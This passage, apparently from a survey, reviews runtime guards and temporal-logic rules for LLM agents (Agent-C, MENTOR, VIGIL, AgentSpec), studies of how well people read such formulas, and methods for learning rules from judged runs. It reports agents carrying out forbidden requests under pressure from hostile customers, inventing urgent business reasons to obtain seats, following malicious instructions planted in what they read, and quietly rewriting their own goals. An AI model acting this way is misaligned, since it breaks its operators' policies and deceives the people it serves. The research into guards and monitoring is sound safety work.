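is satisfiable, which means that at least one complete run starts with this trace and obeys every rule. If the trace is *hours*, *open*, no such run exists and the agent cannot make the call. Requiring the unfinished trace to satisfy every rule already would be too strict, because an agent that had to close every file it opened could then never open one.

This test is more permissive than a shield. A shield removes an action if any possible result could force a breach, whereas Agent-C allows a call if at least one continuation would be compliant. Without its deadline, the stolen-card rule can be expressed in Agent-C's language. Under the definition above, the agent could then log the card before identifying the caller, because the identification might succeed. If it failed, the agent would have a duty it could not perform without breaking a rule.

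After a rejection, the model tries again. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can backtrack during text generation, discarding the words of the rejected call back to the tool's name and letting the model continue differently from there. Commercial models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, backtracking gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 37% for resending the prompt, and used fewer words.

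If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's prompt that lists possible reasons for the failure. The model then has to work out what to do instead. In one retail task, Qwen3-8B first tried to look up an order without identifying the customer. After the rejection, it identified the customer by name and postcode and completed the task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

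The Agent-C paper proves that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any tool call Agent-C allows, and that every run that ends normally complies as a whole. Both guarantees hold for any language model because the proof depends only on the checks.

A run ends when the model writes a reply instead of a tool call. Agent-C then checks whether the rules allow the trace to end there. If a required action is still missing, for example because the agent has opened a file and not closed it, Agent-C discards the reply and ends the run with an error. The agent gets no chance to close the file, so it stays open. The theorem about whole runs excludes such endings, so Agent-C guarantees prohibitions and preconditions but can only detect that a required action is missing.

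The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the database during a check. It covers tool calls but not what the agent tells the customer, and it takes the rules as given, including any mistakes in them.

### Compliance and task success

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and for each field they wrote another 17 in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. For comparison, they ran agents with no guard, with DynaGuard (a language model that judges each call against the written policy) and with AgentSpec (which uses simpler rules triggered by particular events). Newer models have since replaced the two commercial models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

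The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and the percentage in which it also completed the task.

| Model | Guard | Retail: kept rules | Retail: success | Airline: kept rules | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
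| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, so task success is more informative. Task success rose for every model with Agent-C, although a strict guard can easily lower it, as DynaGuard did in retail. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because an unguarded agent gets no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule. But the models evidently also found a permitted alternative in many cases where Agent-C blocked a forbidden action. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C.

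Agent-C made a larger difference with hostile customers. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 5 of the 17 hostile retail tasks. In one task it tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its system prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the forbidden requests. The extra checking increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

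### Mistakes that the solver cannot catch

The researchers wrote the formulas themselves from τ-bench's policy documents and report no help from retail or airline staff. One policy rule requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. No tool call represented that "yes", so the researchers added *action_confirmed*, which the agent is meant to call once the customer has agreed. The formula for cancelling an order requires this call before the cancellation. But an agent can make the call without asking the customer and still satisfy the formula.

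The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a second set of retail rules from the policy. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B got the same score with these rules as with the researchers' own. The paper prints both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile, which is nearly the same as the account rule, and describes both as correct. But the model's version, as printed, omits the researchers' requirement that the profile belong to the customer the agent identified, so an agent could identify Ann and then open Bob's profile.

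The rest of the model's version uses "or" to join six conditions, such as looking up the profile before cancelling an order or before exchanging goods. A Before rule is true if the agent never takes the later action, so the whole list is true of any run that omits at least one of the six actions, which must be nearly every run. Ordinary customers seldom ask for a stranger's profile, so the test was unlikely to expose either fault. If the designers of the language overlooked these faults, a shop manager checking the formulas might too.

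### Telling the agent what to do instead

Refusing a call does not help an agent that does not know what it should have done. Anand and colleagues give an example in which DynaGuard blocked all 50 of an agent's calls, including harmless lookups, while the agent kept repeating the same few requests. In another task, a customer wanted a business-class seat that the travel manual did not allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked any flight.

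Their system, MENTOR, uses the older idea of a shield. It converts the formulas into a game between the agent, which chooses tool calls, and its surroundings, which determine the results, following an approach that Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published in 1989. At each point in the game, it marks the calls that would make a breach unavoidable and those that would bring an open duty closer to completion. When MENTOR blocks a call, the agent receives the sentence of the manual it was about to break and a specific call it may make instead. If the agent tries to finish with a duty still open, MENTOR blocks the attempt and names the duty, although in the main tests it gave up after 25 calls.

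Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five runs. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's success rate in a single run stayed at 67%, so MENTOR made its results more consistent but no better on average. On retail tasks, Haiku improved only from 23% to 26%. Llama 3.1, a small open model, sometimes repeated blocked calls despite the advice. For such models, MENTOR can act directly on text generation by setting the probability of forbidden calls to zero and raising that of useful ones.

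Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent business reason to get a business-class seat. To prevent this, MENTOR has a separate language model read the customer's request before the agent starts, and it accepts an urgent reason only if the customer gave one. The shield therefore depends on how well that model reads the request. On one set of tasks, an agent succeeded in all three of three runs 80% of the time when GPT-4.1 read the requests, but only 2% of the time when Llama 3.1 did. With no shield, the same agent succeeded in all five of five runs 33% of the time, so it did worse with the Llama 3.1 shield than with none.

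Claude Opus 5 wrote MENTOR's formulas from the manuals, and other instances of the model generated test traces and settled disagreements. Anand and colleagues report no check by a domain expert. They also say MENTOR does not suit work that involves conversation with people, which excludes much call-centre work.

### Rules that span a whole run

Some breaches only show when a monitor follows one item through several steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera. It estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to find moving objects such as pedestrians, and checks the format of the result. Every call is permitted and the final check succeeds. But nobody validated the motion estimate, so the car may take a pedestrian for part of the background. The formula that catches this resembles the account rule, with a variable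 x for the item:

$$G\,\bigl(\textit{needs-validation}(x) \land \textit{use}(x) \rightarrow \textit{validated-earlier}(x)\bigr)$$

VIGIL tracks such items from call to call and, like Agent-C, uses a solver to check each new call. On 152 labelled runs it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. If every alarm stopped the agent, about one stop in ten would be needless. VIGIL compiles its formulas from vendors' documentation for the agent's tools. In 216 runs with real vendors' tools it found 34 violations, including one caused by a defect in NVIDIA's own specifications, which the company acknowledged. It cannot detect actions inside a script that don't appear as tool calls.

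Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract, which pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent. If the policy service sends invalid data, for example, the report records a failed assumption, not a failure by the agent. If a duty is still open at the end of a run, their system prompts the agent to carry it out and records a failure only if the agent does not, whereas Agent-C would immediately end the run with an error.

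Their system also searches for conflicts before the agent starts work. It tests whether all assumptions and guarantees can hold in a single trace, and if they cannot, it lists the smallest sets of contracts that conflict. This search misses some important conflicts, such as the one between the rules about identification and stolen cards, because both rules hold in a run where nobody reports a stolen card. The search would find this conflict only if an author added an assumption that a caller whom the agent cannot identify reports a stolen card, and an author who had thought of that case would have little need for the search.

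Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Without a guard, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but held back in only 32% of the forbidden ones. Putting the procedure in its prompt changed these figures to 64% and 94%, while using contracts changed them to 90% and 98%. The prompt worked worst on tasks with ten or more rules, where the agent completed only 18% of the permitted ones. With a weaker version of the model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still stopped 98%.

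The same contracts can score recorded runs, and the scores can depend heavily on a single rule. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but there was no task it completed all four times without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues left out that ban, Claude completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields in all four attempts without breaking any of the remaining rules. A domain expert could say whether the ban matters to customers, but Xiao and colleagues mention none. A language model helped to write the contracts, and people inspected them. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of that company's software.

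### Formulas as a training reward

The floor robot's scenarios imposed a cost during training, and temporal formulas can do the same for a language model. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each formula i a weight wᵢ and score a finished run by the weighted share that it satisfies. If V is the set of formulas that the run broke, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

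A run that breaks one rule out of ten still earns most of the reward, so the model can learn from partial success. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples. On kinds of task it had not seen in training, its share of correct answers rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance score by 17.5. The formulas were only part of the cause, because half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution.

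As with the floor robot, such training guarantees nothing about a single run, and the weighted sum also lets the model make up for breaking one rule by keeping others. Elkoussy and Perez also used the same formulas to monitor seven models that had not had this training. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting it through if the model repeated it, improved compliance for five of them. Ending the run after three breaches of the same rule worked less well for four of the seven than either the warnings or no enforcement, because the models lost the chance to recover.

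A program generated these formulas from reference solutions to arithmetic exercises, in which the tools had names like *tool_a* and *tool_b*, so a domain expert could not have contributed much to them.

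## Can people check rules written in temporal logic?

The designers of Agent-C overlooked mistakes in their own printed formulas. A few researchers have tested whether a domain expert would catch such mistakes. The experiments closest to a domain expert's job used a version of temporal logic made for robots and other machines that move.

### Rules with time windows and thresholds

The formulas for customer-service agents can count steps but not seconds, and they have no way to compare a speed or a distance with a number. Signal temporal logic adds both abilities. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "speed is below 2", and its operators carry a time window. At time t:

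- G with the window [a, b] is true if the statement after it holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F with the window [a, b] is true if the statement holds at one or more moments from t + a to t + b.

Suppose a hospital robot drives across a floor marked out in squares. It has to reach a charger at column 7, row 4, within 20 seconds, and it must never come within one square of a patient who sits at column 5, row 2. An engineer writes:

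$$F_{[0,20]}(x = 7 \land y = 4) \;\land\; G_{[0,20]}(y \ge 3)$$

In words, the formula requires the robot to be at column 7, row 4 at some moment in the first 20 seconds, and to stay in row 3 or higher throughout those 20 seconds. This gets the robot to the charger and keeps it out of the patient's row, but it also lets the robot drive along row 3, through the square next to the patient. A reader who pictures the robot driving along row 4 will probably approve the rule.

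Researchers have often taken ease of translation as a sign that people will understand a formula. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends signal temporal logic for interpretable models partly because its formulas are easy to turn into ordinary language. Formulas that software has learned from data can be much less friendly than the robot's rule. Siu and colleagues quote this one, from research that claims interpretability, as a simple case:

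$$(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2) \lor (\neg\varphi_1 \land \varphi_3)$$

$$\varphi_1 = G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69), \quad \varphi_2 = G_{[473,490]}(v_y \ge 3.31), \quad \varphi_3 = F_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$$

In English, the rule is that either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y is below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491. Anyone can read that sentence aloud, but it is harder to know whether a machine that obeys it will behave safely.

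### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a small version of the safety officer's job. Most came from a pool of volunteers at MIT, but the researchers also recruited from groups that study formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does. Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods, and the researchers lowered any rating that the participant's explanation did not support. After these changes, 13 participants counted as familiar with formal methods and 49 did not.

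The game was capture the flag on a grid. Blue agents had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a starting map and a specification that limited the routes blue could take. A specification was valid only if every route that satisfied it led to a win. Participants chose between three answers: the specification is valid, it is invalid because no route can satisfy it, or it is invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose. They earned money for each correct answer.

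Each case showed participants the specification as a bare formula, as English text with one condition per line, or as a decision tree, a format many researchers consider inherently readable.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the study were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

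The format made no reliable difference. Participants said they preferred the English text, but they did not do measurably better with it. This result directly tests the idea that a formula is interpretable because it translates easily, and it counts against that idea. The symbols were evidently not the main obstacle. A reader of the English version still has to work out everything the conditions jointly permit, which is hard in any notation.

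Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not reliably harder either, although none was very long (17 to 49 symbols). People more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.28).

Siu and colleagues found that 22 of the 25 papers that claimed interpretability without testing it on outsiders also cited no social-science research to support their methods.

### The pull towards "valid"

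Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people searched for one winning route and stopped when they found it, like the reader who pictures the hospital robot in row 4.

In a safety check, approving a bad rule is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. If a safety officer rejects a good rule, an engineer will recheck it, which takes an afternoon, but nobody has a reason to recheck a bad rule that the officer approved. A monitor will then enforce the bad rule exactly as written and let the robot pass right beside the patient, because the rule permits it.

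Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, though by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases. A hospital therefore could not safely use its reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals to double-check.

None of this tests domain experts, since the participants had never seen the game before. A nurse who knows where patients usually sit might notice the danger in row 3 at once. But Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language. Formulas about real things led the computer scientists to reason informally about the things instead of strictly about the formula. A nurse might likewise assume that no sensible robot would drive that close, even though the formula doesn't forbid it.

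### Drawing routes before answering

People might do better if the task forced them to think harder about each specification. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. In their game, a blue agent had to reach a green goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of any of the stationary red players. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications was valid.

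Hurley and colleagues compared three conditions. A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without having to draw routes. A second group had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same with a monitor that rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Condition | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Average time |
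|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no monitor | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with monitor | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between conditions were small enough to be due to chance. Drawing took about twice as long and did not reliably improve accuracy. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a modest improvement on 67% would still be too low for safety work.

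The drawings help to explain the result. A specification is invalid if even one route that obeys it loses, so drawing three winning routes does not prove it valid. In the group without a monitor, participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but did not find a losing route that it allowed.

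One participant used a better method. They imagined that the robot was suicidal and asked whether the specification would stop it from getting caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do better than laypeople or logicians because their work trains them to look for such failures.

They also propose that software could find the awkward routes and show them to the reader. Signal temporal logic suits this because it can measure how narrowly a route keeps a rule. For the condition that the hospital robot stays in row 3 or higher, the margin is

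$$\min_{t \in [0,20]} \bigl(y(t) - 3\bigr)$$

A route along row 4 has a margin of 1, and one along row 3 has a margin of 0. A program that searched for permitted routes with small margins would show the reader the dangerous one.

It is tempting to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress between the two experiments, but the figures are not comparable. With two possible answers instead of three, blind guessing scores 50% instead of 33%. A rough correction assumes that a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among m options. The expected score a is then

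$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{ma - 1}{m - 1}$$

This gives a k of about 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second. Even these figures are uncertain, because guesses in the first experiment leaned towards "valid" rather than being random. The second experiment used longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols), and its analysis left out eight people who gave up, which probably raised the average. The second experiment found no reliable difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on how the researchers set the task.

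### What trained readers misread

Both experiments tested whole specifications, so they could not show which parts of the logic cause trouble. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked at single operators in *Little Tricky Logic*. They tested students who had just had lectures on temporal logic and 29 researchers who had encountered it before, most of whom worked on formal methods. The formulas were short and described simple things, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights. When translating formulas into English, students were wrong 23% to 24% of the time and researchers 15%. When translating English into formulas, students were wrong 47% of the time and researchers 28%.

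"Until" was one of the most misunderstood operators. Half of the students in one class of 57, and 9 of 11 students in a later group, missed that the second condition must come true at some point. The same mistake made the first attempt at the account rule too strict.

Other readers thought that the first condition must stop holding when the second begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no cookie until the homework is done". On that reading, the child would have to eat a cookie as soon as the homework was done.

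Readers also assumed an "always" that was not in the formula. The formula "if the red light is on, the green light is on" constrains only the first moment of a run unless "always" comes before it. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) found that assuming a missing "always" was the most common mistake in their online tutor. About 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, and this mistake accounted for 29% of the wrong answers.

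A mistake about "eventually" shows how natural a wrong formula can look. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula that means "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". Several people wrote:

$$F\,(\textit{red} \land X\, G\, \neg\textit{red})$$

This seems to say that the red light eventually comes on and then stays off for good. Now take a run in which the light is on, off, on, and then off for ever. "Eventually" needs only one suitable moment, and the third state is suitable, because the light is on there and never comes on again. The formula is therefore true of a run with two red states, and it would be true with two hundred. The people who wrote it had assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time the light comes on. A correct version has to keep the light off until then:

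$$\neg\textit{red} \;\, U \;\, (\textit{red} \land X\, G\, \neg\textit{red})$$

Seventeen participants, including two formal methods researchers, made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If "red" is replaced with "refund", a rule meant to allow only one refund allows any number of them, as long as the agent eventually stops issuing them.

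### Judging runs instead of formulas

One response is to keep the formula and explain it better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models write a short explanation beside each formula they produce, and also considers drawing the formula as a timeline. The capture-the-flag experiment's result for English text gives reason to doubt that explanations alone will be enough.

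Another response is to hide the formula and ask the expert only whether particular runs are acceptable. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. Five groups answered several kinds of question, and every group found it easiest to judge a single run. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

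| Group | Judging a run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic, and colleagues | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on the logic | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| Students on the same course after the lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |

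The groups answered different sets of questions, so only figures in the same row are comparable. All the participants had to read a formula and decide whether the run satisfied it. A domain expert who compares a run with what they want does not have to read any logic, so their task may be easier still.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, show how a program can turn such judgements into a formula. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with all the judgements so far. If S is the set of judged runs w with their labels y (1 for acceptable, 0 for unacceptable), the list is

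$$V(S) = \{\psi : \text{for every } (w, y) \in S,\; \psi \text{ is true of } w \text{ exactly when } y = 1\}$$

The program then works as follows:

1. It takes one of the shortest formulas on the list as its current guess.
2. It picks a rival from the list and computes a run that one of the two formulas permits and the other forbids.
3. It asks the person whether that run is acceptable.
4. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer. Whatever the answer is, either the guess or the rival has to go.
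5. If no run can separate the guess from a rival, the two mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.

When no rivals remain, the guess is the rule. The person never sees a formula and never has to invent an example.

Roy and Huang illustrate this with a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Its user wants every pickup to lead to a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. In temporal logic, this is

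$$G\,\bigl(\textit{pickup} \rightarrow X\,(\neg\textit{pickup} \;\, U \;\, \textit{deliver})\bigr)$$

The user first accepts a run in which a delivery follows a pickup and rejects one in which both happen at the same moment. The program then prompts the user to say whether something required is missing, and the user answers that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program uses this hint to choose where to start searching for the rule, though the hint does not fully determine it.

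At one point the program's guess is that every pickup must eventually be followed by a delivery, while the correct rule is still among the other candidates. The guess permits the run *pickup*, *pickup*, *deliver*, because a delivery comes after both pickups, but the correct rule forbids it, because the robot picks up a second object before delivering the first. The user rejects the run, so the program switches to the correct rule. Reaching this rule takes 16 judgements in all, compared with 20 without the hint.

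Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules, including 16 for simulated settings such as an office, a taxi and a grid with a locked door. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the intended one in all 180 runs. It needed 16.2 judgements on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in the simulated settings, where fewer sequences can occur. The longest lists were drawn from up to 5.1 million formulas. The account rule has six parts by Roy and Huang's count, and rules of that size needed about 19 judgements when any sequence was possible, which is a reasonable number to ask of a busy expert.

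Correct hints reduced the number of judgements needed by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm if the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. But when the program used hints to exclude formulas, a wrong hint about the type of problem reduced successful runs from 100 out of 100 to 74, and from 80 out of 80 to 43 in the simulated settings.

Which runs are checked matters as much as how many. In a quicker version, the program compared its guess with only three rival formulas at a time, and in the simulated settings it stopped with the wrong formula 135 times. Roy and Huang then tested these formulas on random runs, and 60 runs exposed only 3 of the 135 as wrong. A safety officer who watches a robot's ordinary runs for a day and sees nothing wrong has therefore learned little about the rare run in which the rule fails. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) also generates runs on which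 candidate formulas give different verdicts, and uses them to refine the candidates.

### What one wrong judgement does

The "user" in these tests was a program that answered each question by evaluating the correct formula, so it never made a mistake. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong answers to future work.

This is a serious gap, because the method has no way to recover from an error. One wrong judgement deletes the intended rule from the list for good. Suppose a nurse misjudges 5% of runs, with each mistake independent of the others. The chance of getting through 16 judgements without an error is

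$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

So the program would discard the intended rule more than half the time. The true error rate might well be higher, because the program picks runs on which two plausible rules disagree, and those are probably the hardest to judge.

A less strict method accepts a formula that disagrees with a few of the labels. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) defines the problem as finding the shortest formula that misclassifies less than a fraction κ of the labelled runs. This protects against labelling mistakes, but it can also discard a real exception. With 16 runs and κ = 0.1, the program may ignore one label. If only one run shows the robot picking up a second object too soon, the program can ignore that run's label and return a shorter rule without the ban. Asking for the same label again would help to tell a mistake from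 an exception, but it would require more judgements.

Examples also cannot always identify the correct rule, even when the expert makes no mistakes. "The robot eventually delivers" and "the robot delivers within 100 steps" agree about every run of up to 100 steps. A longer run can distinguish them, but "within 1,000 steps" then fits the examples as well as "eventually" does. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) uses this pair of formulas to study how much a finite set of examples can reveal. Roy and Huang avoid the problem by limiting the size of the formulas, and in their tests they set the limit one above the size of the correct formula. A real user would not know that size, and raising the limit takes a lot of memory. In one test, a limit of nine parts produced 31 million formulas and took 3.4 GB.

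The expert can object only to what the traces show. If a call centre's traces record only *identify* and *open*, the expert can't see when someone identifies Ann but opens Bob's account. Further questions won't reveal this loophole until somebody adds an event that records whose account was opened.

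## Trigger, check and enforce rules for code, household and driving agents

A runtime assertion is much easier to read than a temporal formula because it specifies only an action, a condition and a response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such assertions and tests it on agents that run code, handle household objects or drive cars. The Agent-C and MENTOR papers use AgentSpec for comparison.

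The checks run outside the model, so they do not depend on the model following an instruction. According to the documentation of Apache Magpie, an open-source project that also keeps its rules in code, a model follows a written rule "most of the time". That is enough for a style preference, but useless for a rule whose breach could reveal a security flaw before its embargo ends.

### A rule for sending money

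Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often gets money, so the agent has no reason to ask for confirmation. But the user may also have a friend or a new employee called Bob. Wang and colleagues' rule makes the agent ask before it pays anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
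```

The first line names the rule. The trigger is the event that makes the system consult the rule; here, the agent is about to make a transfer. The check line contains a predicate, and the exclamation mark means "not". The enforce line gives the response, asking the user, and the last line closes the rule.

Every rule has one trigger, any number of predicates and at least one response. If η is the trigger, P the set of predicates, u the user's instruction and τᵢ the run up to step i, then

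$$\text{the rule fires at step } i \iff \eta \text{ occurs at } i \;\land\; \forall p \in P:\; p(u, \tau_i) = \text{true}$$

A rule without predicates fires whenever its trigger occurs. If no rule fires, the agent's action goes ahead, so the agent may do anything the rule-writers did not think of.

A rule with several predicates applies only when all of them are true, and the language has no "or". Suppose the user also wants the agent to ask about any transfer over $1,000. Adding that condition to the rule above would weaken it, because the agent would then ask only about large transfers to people outside the family. The user would need to write a second rule or have a programmer put both tests into one predicate. The language also has no operators for referring to earlier events in a run, so Li and colleagues could only approximate rules that depend on such events when they compared AgentSpec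 with their own system.

### Where the system steps in

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. In LangChain, the model plans an action, the framework carries it out, the model receives the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. AgentSpec intervenes before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent declares the task finished. It has four responses:

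- **Ask the user.** The agent pauses. If the user approves, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the run ends.
- **Have the model re-examine.** The model learns which rule it was about to break and plans a different action.
- **Run a set action.** The system carries out something the rule-writer chose in advance, such as switching on a car's hazard lights.
- **Stop.** The run ends immediately.

Re-examination gives the weakest protection because it relies on the same model that proposed the forbidden action. The paper's formal definition also does not require checking the model's new proposal before the agent carries it out.

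### Tests on programs, kitchens and cars

Wang and colleagues compared agents with and without rules in three fields. The code agent received 750 risky programming requests of 25 kinds from the larger RedCode-Exec collection. The household agent controlled a simulated robot and received tasks from SafeAgentBench, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. The car ran on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model.

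| Field | Rules | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | The agent tried to run a program 422 times | The rules flagged 333 of these programs |
| Household | 12 | The agent carried out 15% to 79% of dangerous tasks in nine categories, and none in a tenth | It carried out none |
| Driving | 6 | The car broke a law, crashed or got stuck in 8 scenarios | It passed all 8 |

The paper reports that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code runs, but they flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent ran 58 programs that did not contain the bug the prompt had asked for. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were open to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

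Flagging a program also does not necessarily prevent it from running. In this test, the agent asked the user about each flagged program, and the researchers, playing the user, approved 58 of the 333 as harmless. About one question in six was therefore unnecessary, which matters if users get into the habit of approving whatever the agent asks about.

The household rules slightly reduced the share of safe tasks the agent completed, from 59% to 54%. Evaluating the predicates was fast, taking about 3 milliseconds for code and 1 millisecond for household tasks, whereas the agents took 25 and 10 seconds to run. These times exclude any wait for a user's answer or for the model to re-examine its plan.

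Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from risk descriptions in the same datasets, so the results show that enforcement works on dangers they already knew about. They did not compare AgentSpec with any other guard. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that designers of such systems usually introduce each one with its own benchmark. Dantas and colleagues put the AgentSpec study in a group with a moderate risk of bias, citing curated benchmarks, narrow coverage and a lack of independent replication.

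### The judgement inside a predicate

The money-transfer rule is easy to read because it leaves the hard part, deciding who counts as family, to `is_to_family_member`, a function that a programmer has to write. The five lines that the user reads do not show how this function decides. If it compares names, the agent sends the money to the new employee called Bob without asking, but if it compares account numbers, the agent asks first.

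The household rule against spills has the same structure. Its trigger is *pour*, its check is `!is_into_wettable_object`, and its response is to stop. It prevented 96 dangerous tasks. The predicate uses a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, so whoever wrote the list decided where the robot may pour. If the list omits vases, the robot cannot fill one. The predicate's name also suggests that it checks only the target, in which case the robot could pour bleach on a houseplant.

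A predicate can also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by checking whether a program contains a command such as `os.system("rm")`. But a program can delete a file with Python's `os.remove` function without containing that text. A safety officer who reads "check: is this command destructive?" would reasonably assume that the rule covers both.

A rule also misses any action that doesn't match its trigger. AgentSpec's list of robot events includes *pour*, *emptyLiquid*, *drop* and *throw*. If a robot holding a full mug over a laptop chooses *emptyLiquid*, the rule about pouring is never triggered, however good its predicate is. To close this gap, the rule's author has to know which other actions have the same effect and write a separate rule for each.

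*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentSpec rules on agents doing tasks in fields such as banking and travel, with malicious instructions planted in what the agents read. Rules written for one field caught essentially every attack there that led to a forbidden action. The same rules caught almost nothing in another field, because their lists of guarded tools and permitted recipients were specific to the original field. A bank that adds a new payment tool could lose its protection in the same way without anyone editing a rule.

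Some failures are hard to express as a predicate. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three rules, against destructive deletion, sending data out and opening system files. The target failures included an agent quietly rewriting its own goal, which it may do without ever opening a system file. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes a program before finding out whether the change is needed. An experienced engineer would object to the edit even though it breaks no rule.

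Ready-made predicates can help experts write rules. *AutoSpec* uses libraries of 16 to 24 predicates for each field, and its rules can combine them using "and", "or" and exceptions. An expert could choose from such a list without writing code, but could only draw distinctions that a programmer had already supported.

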